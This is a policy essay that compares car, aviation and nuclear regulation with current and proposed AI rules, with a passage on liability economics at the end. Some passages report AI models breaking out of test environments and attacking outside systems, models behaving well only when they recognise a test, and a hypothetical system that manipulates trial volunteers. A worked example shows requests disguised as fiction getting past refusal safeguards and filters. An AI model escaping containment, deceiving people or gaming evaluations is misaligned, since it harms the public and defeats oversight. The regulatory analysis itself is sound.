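# Can safety regulation from cars, aviation and nuclear power work for AI, where one developer's shortcut could harm everyone?

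## How cars, aircraft and reactors are regulated, and how AI is regulated now

Governments use safety regulation to limit the harm that products and industrial plants do to users and bystanders. In the United States, cars, aircraft and nuclear reactors each have a federal regulator with its own statute, technical standards and inspectors. Road deaths per mile driven have fallen by roughly three quarters since Congress passed the first federal car safety law in 1966, and the safety of commercial flying has improved much more.

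Artificial intelligence has no comparable regime. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable yet built (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), largely decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release. A few recent laws require them to explain those decisions and report some failures. People disagree about whether governments should go further and borrow from the regulation of older industries, mainly because some researchers and officials think one developer's mistake could cause a global catastrophe, meaning worldwide harm, up to human extinction, from which recovery is slow or impossible.

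### Externalities, rules and lawsuits

Suppose new brakes cost $400, and driving on worn ones adds, on average, $300 of expected harm to the driver and another $300 to pedestrians and other motorists. A driver who counts only personal costs will keep the worn brakes, because $300 is less than $400, even though the total expected harm of $600 is more than the price of new brakes. Economists call the $300 of harm to others an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one who made the decision. Appeals to good character seldom fix the problem, because the driver doesn't have to be malicious or even unusually careless to make this choice.

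Governments have two main remedies. They can set a rule in advance, such as a yearly brake inspection, or they can impose liability, a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. A driver who expects to pay for injured pedestrians counts the whole $600 when deciding whether to buy new brakes, and the brakes look cheap by comparison.

The standard account of when each remedy works better comes from the economist Steven Shavell. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations:

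- Who knows more about the risk. If the firm understands its own activity better than any official does, liability lets the firm choose the cheapest precaution. If the regulator knows more, a rule does better.
- Whether the firm could pay. A company with $10 million in assets and a 1% chance of causing $100 million of damage creates $1 million of expected harm, but it can lose at most $10 million, so its own expected loss is only $100,000. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof.
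- Whether anyone would sue. Victims may be scattered, the harm may take decades to appear, or nobody may be able to trace it to its source.
- Administrative cost. A regulator has to check everybody all the time, while courts deal only with the cases in which something went wrong.

The first and last of these usually favour liability, and the middle two favour rules. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell showed that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk to the right level when regulators lack knowledge and firms can escape paying, and that using both is generally better. US car law uses both, so a carmaker that has met every federal standard can still be sued over a dangerous design.

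Shavell also thought that existing practice was broadly sensible. The working-paper version, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), concludes that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment should face direct constraints. AI fits this scheme awkwardly because developers know far more about their models than officials do, which favours liability, but no company could pay for a worldwide disaster, which favours rules.

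### Cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. Most of them prescribe a result and leave the design to the manufacturer. For instance, the standard on occupant protection limits the forces on a crash-test dummy in a frontal collision, and engineers choose how to combine belts, airbags and body structure to meet that limit.

In the United States, no official approves a new car before it goes on sale. Under a system called self-certification, the manufacturer tests the design, determines that it meets the safety standards, and certifies this on a label fixed to the car. The regulator, NHTSA, checks afterwards by buying a sample of models from dealers each year and testing them. Americans buy around 16 million new cars and light trucks a year, in hundreds of variants, so approving each design in advance would be a very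 large job. Each defective car also does limited damage before someone notices a pattern.

Noticing the pattern is the second half of the system. A car can meet every standard and still contain a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, such as an ignition switch that cuts out at speed. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. NHTSA collects complaints from drivers, along with the reports that manufacturers must file on deaths, injuries, warranty claims and property damage.
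2. If a pattern appears, investigators open a preliminary evaluation and ask the manufacturer for data.
3. If the concern survives, they move to an engineering analysis, with tests and a closer look at crashes and failed parts.
4. The agency can then ask for a recall. If the manufacturer refuses, the agency can order one and defend the order in court.

Manufacturers start most recalls on their own. A company that concludes its vehicles have a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days, notify owners and provide a free remedy. This system assumes that society can survive the first few failures and that the manufacturer can find the cars again.

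### Aircraft

In aviation, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires prior approval, which means that a product may not be used until a regulator has accepted the evidence that it is safe.

A manufacturer with a new airliner design applies to the FAA for a type certificate. The FAA and the company first settle the certification basis, which is the list of requirements the design has to meet. Most come from published airworthiness standards, and the FAA adds special conditions for novel features that the standards do not cover. The company then uses calculations and laboratory, ground and flight tests to show that the design meets each requirement. Some requirements set numerical limits on how often a catastrophic failure may occur. The process commonly takes five years or more for a large aircraft.

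Under delegated certification, an aircraft manufacturer's own employees do much of the approval work on the regulator's behalf. This arrangement drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019.

A type certificate covers only the design. To build copies, the manufacturer also needs a production approval. It must show that its factory and quality controls will produce aircraft that match the approved drawings. Each finished aircraft then receives its own airworthiness certificate.

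Oversight continues after an aircraft enters service. When the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same type, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair, modify or stop using the affected aircraft or part. An airline may not fly an aircraft that fails to comply. A directive is therefore stronger than a car recall, which the car's owner is free to ignore.

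### Reactors

Nuclear power has the strictest of these regimes and by far the fewest units to regulate, with about a hundred power reactors in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each reactor to a specific operator at a specific site.

Under the older route, a company obtains a construction permit and later an operating licence. Under a newer route, it can apply for a combined licence that covers both. Either way, the applicant submits a safety analysis describing the plant, the accidents that could happen there and the equipment that would contain them. NRC staff and an independent advisory committee of experts review the analysis, and members of the public who would be affected can request a hearing. The first licence lasts up to 40 years, and the operator can apply to extend it. The licence also sets operating limits. If a required safety system is out of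 action for longer than the licence allows, the operator must shut the reactor down.

The review is based on a design principle called defence in depth, which means putting several independent barriers between the hazard and the public. In a typical American reactor, metal cladding surrounds the fuel, a thick steel vessel and its piping enclose the cooling water, and a containment building of steel and concrete encloses the vessel. Backup cooling systems protect these barriers, and there are evacuation plans in case they all fail. Independence is important because three barriers that each fail once in every hundred times they are needed, for unrelated reasons, will all fail together only once in a million. That calculation no longer holds if a single flood can disable all three. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami knocked out most of the backup power and the cooling that depended on it.

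Since the late 1970s, the NRC has also stationed resident inspectors at the plants. These government employees work at the site every day, can enter the control room unannounced, and see when maintenance is skipped or postponed. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules to speed up licensing, so some details of the licensing procedure are changing, but the requirement to have a licence is set by statute.

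### What binds AI developers in December 2026

Lawmakers have mostly decided which models to cover by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is a crude measure of how dangerous a model is, but a developer can calculate it before anyone knows what the model can do.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes furthest. It covers providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission uses 10^23 training operations as a rough threshold for which models count. Providers must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". Its provider must then notify the Commission, test the model (including by deliberately trying to make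 it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that turns these duties into concrete steps. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must still show in some other way that they comply with the duties, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

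The duties have applied since August 2025, but models already on the market then got two more years to comply. On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models and obtain access to them, order corrective measures, and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The office can also have a model taken off the market, which is the nearest thing in AI law to a compulsory recall. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

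According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The office has few staff for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put its model evaluation unit at 36 people. The Commission may evaluate a model before release, but the provider can release it without the Commission's consent. Europe has the power to inspect and recall models, but it has no equivalent of the type certificate.

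In the United States, the binding AI rules come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Only California's law is in force.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state's emergency services office of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report safety concerns. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which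 is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of these large developers and much less for the leading ones.

SB 53 looks a little like self-certification for cars, but NHTSA writes the standard that a carmaker has to meet, while under SB 53 the developer writes its own. The state can punish a developer for violating that standard, but not for setting a weak one.

New York's RAISE Act does not bind anyone until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a short article that quotes the statute, gives thresholds of 10^26 operations and, for the heavier duties, $500 million in revenue, the same as California's. Large developers must register with a new state office and publish a safety framework. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the reports are exempt from the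 state's public records law. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must arise in one of a few ways, including help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's control.

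Fines under New York's RAISE Act run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have set those limits at $10 million and $30 million and forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated it down to something close to California's law. The state seems to intend to enforce the weaker version, since its attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit in November 2026, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law, SB 315, starts in 2027, according to the Chip Dispatch article.

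No federal statute sets safety duties specifically for frontier models. Developers remain subject to general law, including negligence suits and the ban on deceptive business practices. Beyond that, federal policy relies on cooperation. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that directs agencies to strengthen cyber defences and work with industry, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). The order provides for voluntary early government access to models with advanced hacking ability and expressly states that this must not be read as a licensing requirement, according to The Washington Times (2026). The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it in the second week of September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

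On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on each model, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The design resembles defence in depth, but the company hires the auditor and appoints the board. The accord creates no new legal requirement, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, judged that it formalized industry self-regulation as Washington's response to a series of safety failures, while leaving room for later legislation.

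Congress has drafted AI legislation but has not passed it. A bipartisan House proposal from June would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a text that would also override state laws, but in exchange would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). That blocking power would be the first real step toward the aviation model in American AI law. The executive branch has been trying since December 2025 to displace state AI laws without Congress. The privacy group EPIC has contested each attempt, arguing that no president or agency has that power (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The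 November midterms gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, and the incoming chairs are promising to investigate AI companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Federal policy could therefore change in 2027, but it is hard to predict how.

### Why AI might be different, and four views of what to do

People who doubt that the older regimes will transfer usually point to three features of advanced AI.

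Harm from AI could spread further than harm from cars or reactors. A car crash harms the people at the scene, and even Chernobyl, whose fallout crossed much of Europe, left most of the world physically unharmed. A capable model can act anywhere with an internet connection, and borders would not stop a pathogen designed with its help.

Mistakes with AI may also be irreversible. Recalls and airworthiness directives work because the maker can find the product and withdraw it. Once someone has copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, nobody can reliably get them back. In the worst cases people discuss, an accident would leave no one alive to learn from it.

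The remaining feature is that one reckless AI developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe, however careful the others are. This would be a weakest-link risk, meaning that its size is set mainly by the least careful participant. Aviation is different because one reckless airline does not make its competitors' flights much more dangerous.

None of these is settled fact. How far each holds depends on what future systems can do and on how well societies can defend themselves, and much of the disagreement over policy comes down to that. Four positions dominate the debate:

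- Governments should license frontier models much as they license aircraft and reactors, and forbid their release until a regulator has accepted the evidence that they are safe.
- Developers should pay for the risk they create, through stronger liability and compulsory insurance, and should then be free to work out the best precautions for themselves.
- Ordinary law, adjusted step by step as real harms appear, will cope with AI as it has coped with earlier technologies, and heavy rules written now would mostly be wrong.
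- Governments should forbid or cap the most powerful systems, because neither a licence nor a court award is any use against a mistake that nobody can undo.

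## The case for licensing AI the way aircraft and reactors are licensed

People who want governments to license frontier models reason roughly as follows:

1. A sufficiently capable model could do enormous harm, up to a global catastrophe, and nobody could recall it afterwards.
2. The developer knows far more than anyone else about how it trained the model and how the model behaves in tests.
3. The developer collects the profit from a release but bears only a small part of any disaster, so its own decision about when to release will tend to be too lax.
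4. An outside body with the right expertise can tell good evidence of safety from bad.

Therefore the developer should have to prove to such a body that the model is safe before anyone may use it.

In Shavell's scheme, the developer's superior knowledge is a reason to favour liability. Supporters of licensing agree that officials know less, but point out that a government can require applicants to share what they know. Boeing's engineers understand a new airliner better than anyone at the FAA, but Boeing still has to submit its test results. A developer that withholds evidence gets no licence, whereas under liability the victims have to obtain the evidence after the harm. Licensing also assumes that an outside body can judge the evidence, which is the hardest premise to defend and the subject of many objections.

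### Russell, Robinson and Teo

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has defended a version of this argument for years. In 2023 he proposed that governments across the world set a series of red lines, or behaviours that no system may show, whatever its benefits (Fortune, 2023). His examples have included a system copying itself without permission and breaking into other computers. The developer would have to show in advance that its system will not do these things. In AFP's *AI risks 'disaster' without 'cast-iron guarantees'* (2025), Russell asked for such guarantees against mass harm to humans.

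Developers can't currently give such a guarantee, because they train models instead of designing them line by line and can't fully explain why a model does what it does. Russell thinks this is a reason not to release the models, just as regulators would not license a reactor that its designers found too complicated to analyse.

Russell warned at a summit in India that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl might force governments to act, according to Madhyamam's *AI guru Stuart Russell warns of a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster without regulation*. He told NDTV that the head of one AI company had privately called such a disaster the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. The remark is second-hand and the executive is anonymous, so it is weak evidence of what company heads believe. But it fits the history of the older industries, where legislators often acted only after people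 had died. Licensing advocates want governments to adopt the rules before such a disaster happens.

David Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led transparency work on its safety team, resigned in October 2026 with an essay in The Atlantic. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but that the stakes of the inevitable failures rise as the models become more capable (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). As evidence, he cited a series of incidents that summer in which AI agents got out of their test environments. He wants AI labs to work like the aviation or nuclear industry, with redundant safeguards, because people will always make mistakes and no single mistake should "open a door to disaster" (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*). "AI companies don't know how – but other people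 do," he added (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

Robinson saw the work at first hand, so his essay is good evidence of how OpenAI operates, but it supports licensing less directly. The passages in the press concern how a lab should run, with backups and slow planning, and a lab could adopt all of that without a regulator. The case for licensing also requires that labs won't slow down unless somebody makes them. Robinson offers some support for this. He describes his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices and still fall short as the company "sprints from one launch to the next", which suggests that hiring more careful people would not fix the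 problem.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, bases her case for AI safety standards on trust. In a September 2026 post, reported in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026), she wrote that thousands of standards cover how companies build and service aircraft and how airports and airspace operate. Without them, she argued, neither passengers nor crew would board, and civil aviation would never have grown. She expects AI to need similar arrangements "in time to come". Her argument that safety rules help the industry appeals to governments that want both safety and growth.

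Teo's argument fits everyday AI products better than it fits catastrophic risk. Airlines lose money when nervous passengers stay at home, but people cannot escape the risk from a dangerous model by refusing to use it, so distrust among customers would not put the same pressure on its developer. The existing Singaporean measures that Teo cites are a testing toolkit, an institute that evaluates models, and guidance for companies, none of which is a licence.

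### Three designs for a licensing body

A call for licensing leaves open who runs the tests, when they take place and what happens to a model that does badly.

In 2023, researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies proposed a regime of safety standards, reporting duties that let officials see what developers are doing, and enforcement. Developers would assess a model's risks before release and let outsiders scrutinize it. The researchers doubted that voluntary certification would be enough. They suggested that a supervisory authority could punish violations, or that governments could license the deployment of frontier models and potentially their development. Licensing development would let a government stop a training run, rather than only block the release of a finished model that stays on the company's servers.

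In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a plan for a Frontier AI Standards Body led by the United States. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, the body is modeled on FINRA, an industry-funded organization that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Companies would submit models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of deployment in the United States. Requiring companies to take part is weaker than requiring their models to pass the tests, and industry funding raises doubts about the body's independence.

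*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, also from 2026, borrows from the handling of nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. Under its proposal, federal science, defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent examiners would then work inside AI companies, as federal supervisors do at large banks and nuclear plants.

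| Design | Who checks the model | When | What backs it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic proposal of 2023 | The developer, with outside scrutiny | Before release, with monitoring afterwards | Penalties, or refusal of a licence to deploy and perhaps to develop |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body's own testers | Up to 30 days before release | Review eventually becomes a condition of US deployment |
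| Hazard levels and examiners | Examiners inside the company | While the work is under way | Required safeguards, and consequences for hiding known risks |

The timing of a safety review may matter more than it seems to. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could measure their hacking ability, and that the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Because this happened during internal testing, a review that opens thirty days before release could easily have come too late. An examiner on site could have asked beforehand how the company had isolated the test, but might also have missed the flaw, as OpenAI's own staff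 did despite having every reason to get the isolation right.

Some proposals would therefore start regulation earlier. The campaign group ControlAI wants a regulator to license developers in three tiers, with duties before, during and after development. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists gaps in the law that include controls on training and internal use, safety evidence before release, and the power to stop a model.

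A more modest option would keep the safety frameworks that developers already write and add a federal minimum. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes this, with government examiners checking compliance. Developers could then no longer set themselves weak standards, as they can under California's law. ARI also says that the Trump administration is already regularly blocking releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If so, the United States has a kind of prior approval without published standards, and under a formal licensing system developers would at least know what they have to prove.

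Parts of the industry now accept compulsory testing. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government tests before the most advanced models are released, and OpenAI supports stronger public institutions for evaluating models before deployment. Support for testing falls short of support for licensing, because a government can test a model without having the power to block its release.

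### How a safety case works

Under most of these designs, somebody has to decide whether the evidence of safety is good enough. The usual tool is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). The operator explains why its system is safe, and the regulator looks for flaws in the explanation. This approach suits AI in one respect, because nobody yet knows enough to write a detailed rulebook.

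Suppose a developer wants to sell access to a new model. Its tests show that the model, without safeguards, would give real help to someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

The developer has to claim specifically that, if it offers the model to the public through its own servers, the model will give dangerous help with a pathogen fewer than five times a year, which is the regulator's limit for this hazard.

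It argues that a malicious user has to get past two safeguards. The developer has trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and a separate program screens the model's answers and blocks dangerous ones.

To gather evidence, the developer hired experts to attack the system. The refusals failed once in 50 attempts, and the filter missed one dangerous answer in 100. If the two fail for unrelated reasons, both will fail on one attempt in 5,000. The developer expects 10,000 serious attempts a year, so it predicts that about two will succeed.

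The reviewer doubts that the two safeguards fail independently. She examines only the attempts that got past the model's refusals and finds that most disguised the request as fiction. That disguise often fools the filter too, and on these attempts the filter misses one dangerous answer in four. Both safeguards therefore fail in one of every 200 attempts, so 50 attempts succeed each year. She also asks where the figure of 10,000 attempts a year came from, and whether experts with two weeks tried as hard as a determined group with a year would.

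The regulator refuses the application. It offers a narrower licence for vetted laboratories, where it expects far fewer malicious attempts, and requires the developer to report every filter failure. The developer can retrain the filter on the disguised requests and apply again for public release.

The reviewer could find the problem only because she had the records of individual attempts. If she had seen only a summary of the two failure rates, she would have had little reason to object. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that companies currently grant outside evaluators access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. A licensing body would need a legal right to the underlying data.

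### What safety engineers find wanting

Feakins, Habli and Morgan work at the University of York on safety assurance, the discipline that produces safety cases for aircraft and power plants. They argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method for making one.

Their main complaint is that AI safety cases begin too late. A jet engine is safe to fly because its engineers reduced the chance of failure through decisions made throughout the design, and tests before release are only one part of the argument for its safety. Most AI safety cases concentrate on deployment and rest on the developer having looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. A proper case would begin before training, with choices such as which data on biological weapons to leave out, and continue until the developer retires the model.

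Feakins and colleagues also find faults in the arguments themselves. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests on evidence, with no reasoning to explain why the evidence supports it. Another influential framework counts only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only once the damage reaches that level, and who decides. They also object to the suggestion that a company's safety culture matters only for less capable systems. They think it matters more, if anything, as systems become more capable and harder to understand.

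The likely result is what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document written to approve a decision somebody has already made. To prevent this, the York team proposes a running log of hazards, a named person who accepts the remaining risk, and an argument that covers development, deployment and the period afterwards. They sketch such an argument for two hazards, a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction and one that only pretends to share its developer's aims.

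The criticism of timing seems right, and it counts against any scheme in which the reviewer first sees a model a month before launch. Resident examiners would come closer to what the York team wants. But the team's alternative is untested on frontier models, and the team concedes that many of its field's quantitative methods may work poorly on such uncertain systems. A deeper difficulty is that AI developers have nothing like the well-understood physics that lets an engine designer explain why a thicker blade is less likely to crack. A developer can record every decision it made in training and still be unable to say why those decisions should produce an honest model.

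### What the nuclear comparison can support

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025), a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and sorts them by the problem they address. Some cover the early years of nuclear technology, some rivalry between states, and some international institutions and treaties. Only the remaining group deals with domestic safety regulation, the part that bears on licensing. Much of the nuclear analogy is therefore about bombs and has little to do with how a government should license a power plant.

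The works on domestic regulation are fairly new and, in Hatz's judgement, quite optimistic. Several recommend a single external oversight body with a clear mandate, deep technical expertise and a view of a system's whole life cycle. One recommends "affirmative safety", which would require developers to show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance. Others suggest that private auditors examine a company's management and security under public oversight, while public bodies run the most safety-critical model tests themselves.

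Critics of the analogy reply that AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is much harder to detect and monitor than uranium, that private companies lead AI development, and that experts disagree about the danger. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful, because people can draw concepts from nuclear history, learn which approaches failed and discuss ambitious proposals more easily. None of this requires the two technologies to be very similar.

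That is a good argument for studying nuclear history but a much weaker one for copying the reactor licence, because copying an institution does depend on the similarities between AI and nuclear power. The optimism in the literature also does not fairly represent expert opinion. Hatz included only works that draw on the nuclear domain and make recommendations for AI, and a researcher who thought the comparison useless would have had little reason to write one.

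### Approving a product that nobody knows how to test

The most serious practical objection is that regulators can't certify an AI system's safety because nobody can measure it. The Council on Foreign Relations article, co-written by a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and a former chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute, says there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Once models reach the top scores on a benchmark, evaluators can no longer use it to tell them apart. Evaluators also often don't report how uncertain their results are. And a certificate describes a system as it was on one day, but the developer may keep changing it.

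The paper still recommends creating the new body and treats the gaps as requirements for its design. For instance, it proposes keeping AI companies' money out of the process that defines "safe" and "tested". Microsoft likewise wants governments to pay for the science and secure facilities that good tests need. Aviation also offers a partial answer to the problem of a changing product, because a manufacturer needs new approval for a significant change to a certified design.

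Aviation gives some reason to think that licensing can begin before the science is mature. The United States began approving aircraft designs in the 1920s, long before engineers understood metal fatigue well. But approval didn't always catch dangerous flaws. The British Comet, the first jet airliner, met the certification requirements of its day when it entered service in 1952, yet two broke up in flight in 1954 after repeated pressurization had weakened their fuselages. Regulators improved the tests afterwards, but developing a science this way is reasonable only if the world can recover from the failures.

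AI safety tests are immature, but they can still catch bad models. If a model gives an evaluator working instructions for a weapon, the regulator has grounds to refuse a license, even if the test was crude. A model that passes every test is harder to judge. The evaluators may have missed something, or the model may have behaved well only because it recognized the test.

Licensing advocates have to say what the regulator should do if no existing method can prove that a frontier model is safe. If developers must still prove safety, the regulator will refuse every frontier model, and licensing becomes a ban. If the regulator instead approves any model that passes the available tests, the licence will imply more safety than those tests can establish.

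An intermediate step from aviation might help. The FAA issues experimental certificates, which let a manufacturer fly an unproven aircraft under restrictions and without paying passengers while it gathers evidence. A regulator could similarly let a few vetted users try a new model before its public release. This depends on the model staying within its restrictions during the trial, and OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment built to contain them.

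## The case for making developers pay for the risk they create

A licensing body has to decide when a model is safe enough, and nobody yet knows how to measure safety well. Supporters of liability would let the developer decide and make it pay for whatever harm follows.

Suppose a developer is considering two precautions before a release. Three more months of testing would cost $400 million and reduce expected harm to the public by $900 million. Restricting the model to vetted customers would cost $3 billion in lost sales and reduce expected harm by a further $500 million. A developer that pays for all the harm will do the testing and skip the restriction, which is also the best choice for society. The government can get this result without knowing any of these numbers if it makes the developer pay, but a regulator deciding which precautions to require would need all four, and would have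 to get them from a company with a reason to exaggerate its costs.

Liability can also discourage risks that remain when a firm follows every safety rule. Shavell pointed out in 1986 that such a firm pays nothing for the harm it still causes, so it may go ahead with a project whose benefits don't justify the remaining danger. It would drop the project if it had to pay for all the harm.

The argument works only if the developer knows roughly how large the risk is and has the money to pay, and if a court will hold it responsible. All three conditions are doubtful for the worst AI risks.

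### Why a firm that cannot pay takes too little care

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed the behavior of judgment-proof firms, which could cause more harm than they could pay for. His example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on safety.

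Frontier developers are much richer than that utility, but the possible losses are larger too. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 trillion loss. That loss would be somewhat less than the world's annual economic output, or equivalent to nearly eight million deaths at the roughly $13 million that US transport officials have used as the value of preventing one death.

- The expected harm is $100 trillion divided by 10,000, or $10 billion.
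- If the developer is worth $1.75 trillion, that is the most it can lose, so it expects to pay at most $175 million.

The developer therefore bears less than 2% of the risk it creates. A $1 billion precaution that halved the chance of disaster would be worth $5 billion to society but would save the developer only $87.5 million, so the developer would turn it down. The $175 million is a high estimate, since the company's shares would probably be worth very little after such a disaster.

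Shavell found a weakness in each possible remedy. A minimum-assets rule shuts out firms that could cover the expected harm but not the worst case. Extending liability to a parent company or another partner helps only if that partner has money and can control the firm. Criminal penalties may deter people who have little money to lose, but they are costly to impose. Direct regulation is limited by what the regulator knows.

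### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants AI developers to pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. His essay *Your AI Breaks It?* proposes two changes to American law.

The first is strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if it was careful. Victims now mostly have to prove negligence, which means showing that the developer left out a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Weil compares this to a case where someone driving an SUV hits a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether it was reasonable to drive such a large vehicle. In an AI case, it would ask whether the developer ran the standard tests, but probably not whether anyone should have released a system they understood so poorly. Courts already apply strict liability to blasting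 with dynamite and keeping tigers, and Weil thinks they should treat frontier AI the same way.

Strict liability makes the judgment-proof problem worse than negligence does in one respect. Suppose a firm with $200 million could spend $3 million to cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the firm only 1% of $200 million, or $2 million, so it doesn't spend the money. Under negligence, taking the precaution frees the firm from liability and saves it 2% of $200 million, or $4 million, so it does. Shavell proved a general version of this result. But negligence has this advantage only if courts know what proper care is, and Weil's main reason for strict liability is that nobody knows this for advanced AI. A developer could follow every best practice and still release something dangerous.

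Weil's second change applies when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen. In his example, a system running a drug trial struggles to find volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. The case shows that the system will deceive people to reach its goal, and a more capable system with the same flaw might wait for a chance to do much worse.

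In the $100 trillion example, the developer's expected payment falls $9.825 billion short of the expected harm. Suppose the same release also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident that reveals the larger danger. Courts would have to impose punitive damages of 100 times $9.825 billion, or about $980 billion, for each smaller accident to close the gap. The developer could just about pay this, since it is 56% of what the company is worth. It would then expect to pay the full $10 billion, and it would buy the $1 billion precaution as long as this halved the chance of both accidents.

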